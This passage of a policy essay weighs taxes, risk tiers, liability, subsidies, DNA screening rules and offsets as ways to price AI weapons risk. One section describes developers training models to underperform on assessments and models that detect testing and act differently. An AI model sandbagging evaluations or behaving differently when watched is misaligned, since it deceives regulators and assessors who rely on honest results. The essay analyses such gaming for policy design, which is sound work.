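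Governments could avoid testing and tax something easier to measure. Sammet and Wale suggest charging for the size of a model and the amount of data its developer trains it on, mainly to slow the development of very general AI. Companies already record both, but neither indicates much about weapons risk. As Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* explains, a fairly small model can do advanced biological design if it has learned from the right data, and its developer would pay almost nothing. A reader of the proposal also objected that 1,000 motorists do about 1,000 times as much harm as one, while the risk from AI does not grow in proportion to the number of firms.

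### Paying companies to fail a test

Under the hypothetical tax of €1 million per point of risk, a company saves €15 million if its model's score falls by 15 points, whether the model has become safer or has only become worse at the test. Faivre and Cen warn that a badly designed tax encourages this kind of gaming.

A developer could easily game the assessment. It could train a model to answer questions like those in the test poorly without removing the underlying knowledge. It could give assessors too little time to learn how to get good answers, which matters a lot when novices using a model score only half as well as the model does alone. Or it could submit the product with strict filters and loosen them later. Developers also often change filters for innocent reasons. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports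 that Fable 5.2, the more restricted version of Mythos 5.2, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust.

Assessors could keep their questions secret, retrain a copy of the model to bring out hidden abilities and test it again after release, but they would still have to deal with models that behave differently when tested. Among Anthropic's recent models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 most often generated statements that they might be in a test, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. If a model did worse whenever it detected a test, its developer would pay less tax without having cheated.

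Independent assessors would also need money and laboratories. In November 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which could in principle run trials like Active Site's more often. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more. The companies' funding would create a conflict of interest if the lab's results ever determined how much tax they owed.

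### Would broad tiers be enough?

A score from 0 to 100 is far more precise than the evidence behind it when the right price could be $1 million or $100 million. Two or three broad tiers would better reflect this uncertainty. Evaluators would only have to decide, for example, whether a model gives novices real help with known weapons, and whether it can help experts make new ones.

Developers already make such decisions. *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons* (Jackson, 2025) quotes OpenAI's definition of its "high" level, at which a model could give "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training". This is close to Anthropic's CB-1, but each company wrote its own definition and applies it itself. A shared system would need one set of definitions and an outsider to apply them.

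A tax based on risk tiers would also need clear boundaries between them. Thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not belong in CB-2 but complains that Anthropic never says what result would have put it there. The results improve a little with each model, and each time the company decides that they have not improved enough. If moving up a tier added €50 million to a company's tax bill, the company would have a strong reason to dispute a borderline result. The tax would also give it no reason to make a model safer unless the change moved the model down a tier.

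Governments would still have to choose the charge for each tier with little evidence. Even without a charge, though, a tier can determine which safeguards a developer must have. Anthropic already sells its latest model in two versions. Fable 5.2 is widely available but blocks most biology research tasks, while organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for such work can apply through a verification programme. To require something similar of every company, a government would need to know which models were dangerous enough to need such safeguards, but not how many dollars of damage each was likely to cause.

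## Would taxes, liability or subsidies make developers safer?

A government that could sort AI models into risk tiers could order the developers of dangerous ones to install safeguards, but Pan and Cheng prefer a tax because it lets each developer find the cheapest way to reduce the danger. Other proposals would make companies pay after a disaster, subsidise their safety research or protect careful companies from lawsuits.

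### What a tax changes

Suppose a chatbot scores 40 under the invented tax of €1 million a year for each point of risk. Its developer can remove the first ten points for €200,000 each, the next ten for €700,000 each and a third ten for €1.5 million each. It will remove twenty, because each of those costs less than the tax it saves, and pay €20 million a year on the rest. At €2 million a point, it would remove all thirty. Economists say such a tax works at the margin, because the company compares the cost of each further improvement with the tax it would save.

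A flat licence fee of €20 million would raise as much money but would not make the chatbot safer, because adding safeguards would not reduce the fee.

According to Faivre and Cen, companies can respond to a corrective tax in three ways: do less of the taxed activity, switch to something less harmful or raise their prices. Higher prices often reduce harm too, because customers buy less. But if the chatbot had a billion users, even a €40 million tax would add only four cents per user a year, too little to discourage an attacker. A tax on weapons risk therefore has to change the model or its safeguards.

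### What should the tax count?

A good tax base is something officials can verify and a company can reduce, and reducing it should make people safer. None of the main candidates meets all three conditions well.

| Tax base | How a company could cut its bill | Likely effect on weapons risk |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue or profit | Earn less, or report the income elsewhere | Almost none |
| Computing power used in training | Train smaller or more efficient models | Weak, because small specialised models can be dangerous |
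| Tokens, the pieces of text a model processes | Give shorter answers | Almost none |
| Risk tier | Add safeguards or remove dangerous abilities | Direct, if the tests are sound |

Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but its relationship to a model's ability keeps changing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about 400% more efficient each year. At that rate, a model of the same ability would need only a fifth of the computing power a year later, and its developer would owe a fifth of the tax. A tax on all training would also raise the cost of teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests.

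Risk tiers track the harm most closely, although the scores behind them are uncertain. But Ball points out that developers update their models almost weekly, so an assessor may have tested a version no longer in use. He would regulate the company and its safety practices instead of each model.

A tax on revenue can still be useful for raising money. In the 2026 financial year, Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, up to $10 million. A levy of 0.1% on $10 billion of AI revenue would raise $10 million a year. Faivre and Cen add that Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate.

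### Who pays and who leaves

A taxed developer may not bear the cost of the tax. If it has few competitors, it can pass the tax on to smaller firms that build products on its model, and those firms may have no way to make the model safer.

A company might also move its training, data centres or reported profits to a country without the tax, which economists call leakage. A tax on sales to customers in a particular country is harder to avoid, because the customers stay where they are. But taxes on sales and tokens do little to reduce the risk from weapons.

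Companies that stay and pay may feel entitled to carry on as before. In an experiment published in 2000, several Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw the fine as the price of extra care. Faivre and Cen are most worried about this effect when money cannot undo the harm, as with unsafe AI development.

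### A price or a limit?

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman examined when a government should tax a harmful activity and when it should limit the quantity, given that governments rarely know what it will cost companies to reduce harm. A tax caps what a company will spend to avoid each unit of harm, but the government can't be sure how much harm will remain. A limit fixes the amount of harm but leaves the cost uncertain.

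Suppose ten companies each have one unsafe model. Making a model safe costs either €8 million or €12 million, and the government thinks the two are equally likely. The table compares the average total cost of safeguards and harm in two situations. It leaves out the tax, which only moves money from companies to the government.

| Policy | Each unsafe model does €10 million of harm | Five unsafe models do no harm, but a sixth causes a €1 billion disaster |
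|---|---|---|
| Tax of €10 million per unsafe model | €90 million | €540 million |
| Tax of €13 million per unsafe model | €100 million | €100 million |
| Permits for five unsafe models | €100 million | €50 million |

When every model without safeguards does the same harm, the €10 million tax works best, because companies install safeguards only if they cost less than the harm. The same tax fails when a sixth model without safeguards would cause a disaster and safeguards turn out to cost €12 million, because all ten companies pay the tax instead of installing them. Permits prevent the disaster whatever safeguards cost. Weitzman's general rule is that limits are better than taxes when the harm from each additional unit rises more steeply than the cost of avoiding it.

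The case for limits in this example assumes that the government knows how many unsafe models it would take to cause a catastrophe. If that threshold were equally likely to be any number from one to ten, each unsafe model would add €100 million of expected harm. Every company should then install safeguards, and a €13 million tax would have the same effect as a ban on unsafe models.

An attacker needs only one unsafe model, so the first one may account for nearly all the harm, and permits allowing five would then give almost no protection. The theory therefore supports a limit of zero, which in practice means requiring safeguards from every developer. A high enough tax could achieve the same result, but the government would have to guess the rate.

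Tradable permits also need a unit, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes annual allowances for the electric power that companies use to run their models, but not to train them. Each company's free allowance would be the amount of computing it does multiplied by a standard for power use per computation, with adjustments for particular companies. A company that used 10% less power than the standard could sell its spare allowances.

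This might save energy, as Bornstein and Bedi intend, but it would do little to reduce weapons risk, because asking a model how to make a poison uses about as much power as asking it for a recipe. More efficient models are also cheaper to run at home, where the developer can't monitor their use. Permits aimed at weapons risk would have to be issued per dangerous model, and a company that bought one could then release a model that the government thought too dangerous for others to release.

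### A free model that nobody can recall

Suppose a laboratory spends $6 million on training a biology model and publishes the weights for free. A tax on revenue or tokens would raise nothing, because the laboratory has no sales and nobody counts the tokens that people process at home. A tax imposed after thousands of people have downloaded the model would not remove their copies. A 10% tax on training spending would cost the laboratory $600,000, but it could avoid the tax by training the model abroad.

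The charge therefore has to come before release, when the government knows least about how people will use the model. Faivre and Cen also recommend taxing early in production when harm is hard to reverse, as with the unrestricted release of powerful models without safeguards. If an assessor expected the model to add $100 million of damage a year for two years, until similar models were common, a corrective tax would be $200 million.

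The laboratory could not pay the tax, which would effectively ban it from releasing its model. A company with a large advertising or cloud-computing business could pay and publish a model that would help attackers just as much.

The tax would drop once similar models existed, so each developer would have a reason to wait for another to publish first. The delay could give defenders time to prepare, but it would end as soon as a developer in a country without the tax published a similar model.

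A refundable payment might be easier to accept. Bornstein and Bedi suggest that AI companies pay a deposit and get it back with interest if a model causes no safety problems within a set period. A small laboratory would probably have to borrow the money, and a cautious lender might want an independent test of the model first. But the police may never learn which model an attacker used offline, so developers of dangerous models would usually get their deposits back too.

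Governments could instead tax or regulate the cloud companies that run open-weight models for customers. This would reach many users of the largest models, which need expensive hardware, but not people who run smaller models at home.

Exempting open-weight models from a tax on weapons risk would reward companies for giving up control of their models. A company that owed €40 million a year for a model on its own computers could avoid the tax by publishing the weights. Faivre and Cen mention such an exemption, but for taxes on harms that come from the pursuit of profit. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of the most advanced open models probably still outweighed their added risks.

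A price therefore adds little here. It would be simpler to require a test before release and forbid developers to publish weights above a certain tier. That rule would still reach only known developers in countries that adopted it.

### Paying after a disaster

Under tort law, people who suffer harm can sue whoever wrongfully caused it. A court can look at the actual damage, while a tax has the weakness of relying on an estimate of the danger made in advance. But a company cannot pay more than it has. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, doubts that any AI company could pay for a large catastrophe on its own. If an AI company worth $100 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected damage is $100 million a year. The company can expect to lose only $10 million a year, because bankruptcy protects it from the rest.

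If an AI company could not pay all the damages it owed, Friedman would make the other leading AI companies pay the rest, with riskier companies paying more. Many American states use a similar arrangement to protect the customers of failed insurers. If there were five leading companies worth $100 billion each, victims of a $1 trillion disaster could recover up to half of their losses.

If all five created the same risk, each would expect to lose $10 million a year from its own disasters and $40 million from its rivals'. Each would therefore have a strong reason to share safety tools and demand inspections, although competition law might have to allow this. But a company might become careless because others would share the cost. Friedman's main answer is that the responsible company should lose everything before the rest pay anything. The scheme would still leave out foreign companies that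 the courts can't reach and small developers with no assets to lose.

Ball has more basic doubts about lawsuits. Only about half of the money that American companies pay in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the government's vaccine compensation programme. Most cases are dismissed or settled, so courts set few precedents. Lawyers also tend to pursue the richest company involved. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If it had harmed someone, he thinks Anthropic would have been the easiest to sue, whether or not it was most at fault.

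He also compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators do not pay for frauds people commit by phone. The comparison is weaker for weapons, because an AI company can test for a few dangerous abilities and block them without listening to everyone's conversations. Developers of open-weight models would have more trouble defending themselves, since a lawyer could always argue that keeping the weights private would have been safer.

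Catastrophe bonds would raise money before a disaster. Investors put cash into a fund, and an AI developer pays them a high return for taking the risk. If a specified disaster happens, the fund pays for damage and the investors lose their money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests charging safer developers less, based on independent assessments. It assumes investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and demand a return of 10–14%. At that return, if five companies each paid $10 million a year, the fund could hold $350–500 million.

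That is at most 0.05% of a $1 trillion disaster, and even the $3–5 billion that AI Frontiers hopes for later would be less than 1%. The bonds might be more useful as a source of information, because if investors refused to buy at a plausible price, it would show that they thought the risk was higher. But investors can lose only what they put in, so the price would depend on the chance of a payout and not on how many people might die. The contract would also have to define the disaster. A court could take years to decide who was responsible, while an automatic trigger might not cover the disaster that happened.

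### Paying for safety research

Subsidies are easier for companies to accept. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a 25% tax credit in its *AI Security Tax Incentive*. To qualify, a company would have to spend more on safety research than in the previous year, publish its findings with sensitive details removed, and maintain a public safety policy. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

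The rule about extra spending should stop companies from claiming credit for what they already do, but a company could exploit it by cutting its spending and then restoring it. If the credit covered only the increase over the previous year, a company that went from $100 million to $50 million and back would get $12.5 million, while one that spent $100 million every year would get nothing. Comparing each year with an average of several earlier years would make this less profitable.

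The credit would also cover eight fields, including research on bias and on cooperation between people and AI. Work on those two topics may deserve support, but it does little to prevent a biological attack. Even useful research helps only if the company applies it, and a credit for research does not reward a company for delaying a profitable release.

In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Arbel (2025) proposes a tax credit for customers who buy AI that an independent body has certified as safe, similar to the subsidies some governments offer for efficient appliances. He would also raise taxes on unsafe developers and make them repay earlier tax benefits. The credit might lead customers to prefer safer products, but it would not influence which model a terrorist chose. Because companies may present ordinary work as safety research, Arbel would also require detailed records.

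### Certificates and private inspectors

Ball would reward careful companies with legal protection. A government commission would license private organisations to set safety standards and inspect AI developers every year. Developers that chose to join and passed would be protected from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If an organisation did its job badly, it could lose its licence, and all its clients would then lose their protection. Companies would therefore have a reason to avoid the most lenient organisation.

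Protection from lawsuits is worth little to a company that doesn't fear them, so it may not attract a small developer with few assets to lose. It could also leave the victims of an attack without compensation. Ball suggests that full protection could end at a certain number of deaths or at $500 million of damage. This would restore the threat of lawsuits for the worst disasters, though companies could not afford to pay for that much damage.

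Private inspectors need good incentives too. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which every AI company must hire one. A careful inspector has extra costs of 1 and catches 60% of unsafe companies, while a careless one catches none. Companies can see which kind they have, and many behave safely only if the inspector is careful. The government can offer a payment of 1.2 in either of two ways.

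| When the government pays | Careful inspector's profit | Careless inspector's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Only when the inspector catches an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Always, unless the inspector misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

The first method pays inspectors only for finding unsafe behaviour, so a careful inspector who deters companies from it has nobody to catch. Inspectors then learn to be careless, and companies go back to unsafe work. The second method also pays inspectors for preventing unsafe behaviour. It fails if companies stay unsafe whatever the inspector does, because a careful inspector then misses too many of them and loses money.

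The government also has to find what the inspectors missed, so it still needs its own experts. An attack might be the first clear evidence that the inspectors missed a weapons risk.

### Screening orders for DNA

Sellers of synthetic DNA already face many of these problems. Laboratories order custom DNA online, and a careful seller checks whether the sequence resembles part of a dangerous organism or toxin and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. In 2002 scientists showed that they could build poliovirus from synthetic DNA. By the mid-2000s, private groups had developed screening software that sellers could choose to use (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

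Many sellers now follow a common standard, but Gammack writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that his company and others want a law because competitors that skip screening may win customers. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means refusing a sale. The shared software presented in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* should make screening tools cheaper to develop, but sellers would still have to investigate suspicious orders and turn some customers away.

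The United States first used its research budget to change this. In 2024 the White House told scientists with federal life-science funding to buy only from sellers that screened. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and the White House published it on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the new rules, which take full effect in October 2027. Approved sellers must:

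- screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- check who their customers are and report suspicious orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The rules also cover benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New machines must block any job that verified software has not approved.

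A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. A laboratory might save a little money by placing an unscreened order, but it could put far larger grants at risk. The government could create this incentive without estimating the damage from an attack because it already controlled the grants.

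But companies and individuals who use private money can still buy from anyone. NTI notes that sellers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that attackers would look for these sellers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further objections from American specialists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that someone could split an order into pieces too short for the rules to cover. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that older benchtop machines remain in use, and that people can make dangerous pathogens without synthetic DNA. Gammack adds that AI can design sequences that do not resemble any known threat, which makes them harder to detect.

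Congress is considering bills that would go further. The Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis companies screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). It would still not cover sellers abroad. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis companies are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that some foreign sellers may adopt screening to keep their American customers, but companies that sell only in their own country would not have that incentive.

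FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter in favour of a screening law, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The law would cost their companies little, because DNA sellers and their customers would bear most of the expense. NIST has to write the standards and test the software, but the policy makes this work depend on available funding. A small levy on AI revenue could pay for the work, but it would be almost useless as a corrective tax.

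## Can companies offset risk by helping security work?

Pan and Cheng's offset clause would let an AI company subtract the value of its security work from its tax. In the invented example, a €4 million tool for nuclear inspectors cut a company's tax by €10 million, so the public would lose unless the tool prevented at least €10 million of harm.

### What an offset has to prove

People have traded carbon credits for about two decades, so they have had time to work out what can go wrong. Suppose an airline emits a tonne of carbon dioxide and pays a landowner to keep a tonne stored in trees. The swap leaves the climate no worse off only if it meets five conditions:

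- **Same kind of harm:** the tonne in the trees makes up for the tonne from the aircraft. With carbon dioxide it does, because the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere.
- **Additionality:** the landowner would have cut the trees down without the money.
- **Measurability:** someone can estimate how much carbon the trees hold, and picks a low figure when unsure.
- **Permanence:** the trees don't burn down ten years later.
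- **No double counting:** the airline and another buyer don't both claim the same tonne.

### How the suggested contributions do

Pan and Cheng suggest several ways for an AI company to earn credit, and each has trouble with at least two of these conditions.

A tool that looks for anomalies in data from nuclear plants does fairly well on additionality, because inspectorates are almost its only customers and few companies would build one without a reward. But two American government laboratories are already developing such a model, and a company's version might only save those laboratories money. Engineers could measure the tool's accuracy by adding fake thefts to plant data and counting how many it found, though that would not show how many real thefts it deterred. The bigger problem is that the tool addresses a different kind of harm from the one a chatbot is likely to cause. IAEA safeguards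 are aimed at governments, while a chatbot probably helps small groups most, mainly with biology and chemistry.

Export-control screening is a closer match, because a group that gets its instructions from a chatbot may still have to buy equipment. But exporters already have to check their customers, and many pay for software to do it. Toshiba, for example, uses a name-matching tool from a commercial supplier, Babel Street. A credit would mostly reward sales that would have happened anyway, unless it covered only tools for people who could not afford them, such as customs officers in poorer countries. Pan and Cheng think models that can describe images might help those officers recognise sensitive goods. The number of shipments a tool flags would be a poor measure of success, because a tool that raises more false alarms also flags more shipments.

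For facility security, Pan and Cheng describe software that lets guards search surveillance footage in ordinary language, and artificial images for training cameras what to look for. Nuclear operators already have to guard their plants, so it is again doubtful that a company's help would add security they wouldn't have provided anyway. The benefit also lasts only while someone maintains the software, and a thief can choose a different site.

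The benefits of research and teaching are the hardest to measure. A grant might lead to an idea that prevents an attack 15 years later, or to nothing. Assessors would be tempted to count the money spent instead, as the US Energy Department counted the scientists it paid. A company could also easily count the same spending twice by claiming both an offset and a research tax credit for it.

How long an offset must last depends on the risk it is meant to balance. If a model stays on the company's own computers, a year of help with security work could reduce a year of tax. But nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, so a tool that the company maintains for three years would have to offset a risk that has no end date.

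### The record of carbon credits

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies covering 2,346 projects. Most of the studies compared a project with similar forests, households or wind farms that received no credits, or with the same plant at a time when it could not earn them. The kinds of project they covered had received 972 million credits, each representing one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent. About 812 million of those credits, or roughly five in six, probably did not represent a real reduction.

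| Type of project | Share of credits that matched real reductions | An important reason for the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Wind farms in China | No detectable reduction | Farms with credits were no less profitable than farms without them |
| Forest management in the United States | No detectable reduction | Owners enrolled forests that they already logged lightly |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Developers overestimated how much people used the stoves and how much fuel they saved |
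| Destroying sulphur hexafluoride (SF6) | 16% | Plants produced more gas to destroy |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% | Developers predicted too much logging without the project |
| Destroying HFC-23 | 68% | Plants produced more gas to destroy |

The American forests show how additionality can fail without anyone lying. The rules often compared each forest with the regional average. Owners who had logged less than average for decades could therefore earn credits without changing anything, and they had the most reason to apply. An AI scheme that compared companies with an industry average would similarly attract those that already gave the most to security work.

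In a trial in India, researchers gave efficient stoves to 96 randomly chosen households out of 187. About 40% of the 96 kept using their old stoves as well, and the group burned no less wood than the households that weren't given stoves. A nuclear inspectorate could similarly install a free detector and ignore its alerts, so an assessor should reward recorded use, not just delivery.

If AI offsets matched the carbon average, a €10 million credit would represent about €1.6 million of real safety. The studies covered only about a fifth of all carbon credits, so the average could differ for other kinds of project. But Probst and colleagues think their estimate is probably too high, because it leaves out double counting and forests that later burn down.

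### Paid to pollute

The industrial gas projects failed in a more alarming way. HFC-23 is a waste gas from making a refrigerant, and a tonne of it warms the climate as much as thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide. Destroying one tonne therefore earned thousands of credits. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* explains that those credits could be worth more than the cost of destroying the gas, so a plant could make money by producing extra gas to destroy.

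*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) then studied plants in Russia. According to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, three large projects there removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and raised gas production to unprecedented levels. At the SF6 projects, waste gas reached up to 85 times the standard value that climate scientists use.

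These projects easily met the additionality condition, because hardly any plant would have destroyed the gas without payment. They went wrong because the plants controlled how much gas there was to destroy. An AI company could have similar control. If it earned a credit for every AI-designed toxin its screening software was trained to recognise, it could use its own models to design more toxins.

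### Stricter rules and their cost

Carbon-market rules have since become stricter. Probst and colleagues report that Verra and the Gold Standard, two large credit issuers, stopped accepting wind farms in most countries, although a newer rival, the Global Carbon Council, still accepts them. The United Nations also tightened its rules on HFC-23, but demand for credits had fallen, so most plants stopped issuing them before they had to apply the new method.

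A new UN carbon market under the Paris Agreement issues fewer credits when the emissions reduction is uncertain. In October 2026 its supervisors told cookstove developers to put some credits into a reserve, in case fire or logging destroys the forests they claim to protect. The supervisors refused an exemption that the UN's own environment programme had requested, according to UA.News' *COP31 draft decision calls for review of UN carbon market rules*. To help prevent double counting, the UN launched a registry in November that tracks credits from issue to use. It is for countries without a registry of their own, which will begin training and trial runs in 2027, according to Báo Mới's *COP31*.

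The stricter rules have met resistance. At the COP31 climate summit in November 2026, a group of countries that includes China, India and Saudi Arabia worried that the combined requirements would hold projects back. An early draft decision asked the supervisors to study the combined effect of their cautious assumptions on the number and price of credits. The European Union, Switzerland and Senegal opposed lowering the standards. An AI scheme would also need rules strict enough that most credits mean something but not so strict that few companies apply, and it would have no unit as easy to define as a tonne of gas.

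### What AI companies already give

AI companies already do some security work without any credit for it. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, on software that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic reports that in tests on hundreds of invented prompts, the software caught 94.8% of the worrying ones and raised no false alarms. With real users, however, it flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic offered the method to its rivals through an industry group.

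This work was useful, but most of it would not deserve an offset. The software protects Anthropic's own product, so a tax on risk would already reward it through a lower risk score. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to work with the agency. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the partnership began with finding safe ways to use Claude in top-secret settings. Anthropic would have the strongest claim to a credit for sharing the method, if other companies used it.

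In May 2026, OpenAI started a programme that gives approved developers of defensive tools free access to GPT-Rosalind, its biology model. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names several partners, including a company that screens DNA orders by what a sequence would do and an organisation that aims to develop vaccines against new epidemics within 100 days. OpenAI also offers the model to businesses, and the drug company Amgen has praised its work with OpenAI. R&D World describes the programme alongside OpenAI's growing government business, which includes a $200 million pilot for the Defense Department. OpenAI may therefore be giving free access out of generosity, as advertising, or both.

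*UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two companies have promised Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab computing, credits for using their models, and technical support, rather than cash. Suppose a company spends £30 million to supply model use that it normally sells for £100 million. If the government valued the gift at the normal price, the company would gain £70 million, even if the lab left half of the credits unused. Only the company knows the true cost, and, like the gas plants, it would have an incentive to give away as much as possible.

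Other gifts give the donor a direct advantage. Biohub, a non-profit building public datasets on human cells, lets its commercial funders work with the data before everyone else, according to CNA's *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*.

All these companies contributed without an offset, so crediting the same work next year would add nothing unless they would otherwise have stopped or the credit persuaded them to do more. Nobody can observe what they would have done without the credit. Researchers could test the effect of credits on the Chinese wind farms because there were 2,051 farms, 1,494 with credits and the rest without. There are only a few leading AI companies, so an assessor would have to rely mostly on what each one said about its plans. If the scheme rewarded only increases over past contributions, companies could delay contributing until it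 started, which is the same weakness as in the research tax credit.

Malte Toetzke, one of Probst's co-authors, told the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2024) that carbon credits make sense for projects that are hard to finance otherwise. An AI scheme could follow the same rule by listing a few eligible kinds of work in advance. Tools for nuclear inspectors would probably qualify, while export screening for large companies would not.

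### Can a better detector cancel a dangerous release?

Even a contribution that was clearly additional might reduce a different risk from the one the company increased. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack is 10 in 100,000, the chance of an equally bad attack with stolen nuclear material is 1 in 100,000, and the company's new chatbot doubles the chance of the biological attack. A perfect nuclear detector could remove at most 1 in 100,000, which is a tenth of the risk the chatbot added. Building more detectors would not make up the difference, because the first would already have removed all the nuclear risk.

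OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) says that evaluation must cover "both sides of the ledger", meaning the misuse that AI makes easier and the defences it improves. Measuring both is sensible, but governments have no common unit that would let them subtract one from the other.

The strongest argument for offsetting is that some defences block the same attack that the model makes easier. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a workable plan and a 40% chance of getting the materials, so the overall chance of success is 4%. A chatbot raises the chance of finding a plan to 20%, which raises the overall chance to 8%. If better DNA screening then cuts the chance of getting the materials to 20%, the overall chance returns to 4%. Screening would work whichever model the attacker used, including an open-weight one, so it might reduce risk more than any filter the developer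 could add to its own model.

This is a good argument for paying for screening, but a weaker one for letting a company release the chatbot in exchange. The attacker's chance would have been only 2% with better screening and no chatbot. Economists might accept 4% if the chatbot was valuable enough and safeguards were very expensive, but they would need to know all these percentages, and the available evidence isn't enough to estimate them even roughly. An attacker who didn't need synthetic DNA would also avoid the screening altogether. Hindustan Times reports that RAND recommends several layers of protection because no single one is enough. A company that removed one layer because another had improved would give up that extra protection.

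Defences can also take much longer to build than a model takes to spread. Intercept's *Ending respiratory infections* describes a $500 million fund, backed by Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among others, for drugs that block many respiratory viruses at once and for devices that clean the air. If each infected person would normally infect three others, about 67% of people need protection to stop the spread. A drug that worked for 90% of users but reached only 60% of the population would protect 54%, so stopping the spread would also require cleaner air. The fund expects mid-stage trial results for its most advanced drugs in three to four years, and other products will probably take more than five to seven years to reach the market.

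But these defences can be worthwhile without offsetting a company's risk. Intercept estimates that respiratory infections already cost the world about $600 billion a year in lost productivity, so better protection would be valuable even if nobody ever attacked.

### Paying for defence without offsets

Governments could ask AI companies to pay for defence without reducing what they owe for dangerous models. For example, every large developer might pay a small share of its revenue into a fund run by specialists. Nobody would need to calculate how much defensive equipment, such as detectors, offsets the risk from a chatbot. The fund would still have to avoid paying for work that would happen anyway, but specialists can probably judge whether a research project lacks money better than they can judge a company's intentions. The fund should collect cash rather than free access to models, which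 ties researchers to the donor's product.

Companies already back a similar scheme for a different purpose, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which supports research into making AI systems behave as intended. Its backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and public bodies in Canada and Australia, according to the UK government. In *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, O'Prey and Teran recommend that governments, industry and philanthropists jointly fund research on safeguards where AI meets biology. Their recommendation followed an exercise in which officials responded to a fictional AI-assisted pandemic that killed 60 million people. The payments would probably have to be compulsory to prevent free-riding.

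A prize suits a tool whose performance can be clearly tested. Governments could offer €10 million for the first program that detected 90% of simulated thefts from a nuclear plant and raised no more than one false alarm a month. They would pay nothing for failures and would not have to guess which company was most likely to succeed. But small teams might not be able to afford the work without advance funding, and competitors could design their programs to detect the simulated thefts rather than real ones.

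In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay a set price for a product that doesn't exist yet, if it meets agreed standards. This helps when a company could build something useful but doubts that anyone will buy it. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to help buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Suitable vaccines were already nearly finished, so the commitment probably did more to expand production than to speed up research.

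Air-cleaning devices might need a similar promise, because offices and schools rarely think about airborne disease between pandemics. Intercept has brought together interested buyers, including Anthropic, Meta and JP Morgan, to advise on what customers want. A firm order would give manufacturers much more confidence than advice. Governments could commit to paying a yearly fee for inspection software, but only as long as it passed new tests and inspectors kept using it.

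## Could trade benefits and penalties bring countries in?

Companies will pay into a safety fund only if their governments make them, and each government would rather leave that to other governments. In the five-state example, a state preferred acting to waiting only if the penalty exceeded 7. Pan and Cheng hope that trade can supply the penalty, as in William Nordhaus's plan for a climate club.

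### How Nordhaus's club works

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) starts with the price a country would put on carbon dioxide if it considered only its own interests. If a tonne does $25 of damage worldwide, a country with a tenth of the world economy suffers about $2.50 of that damage and will charge its polluters $2.50. If every country did this, given the actual sizes of their economies, the world's average price would be about 12% of the price that would reflect the full damage.

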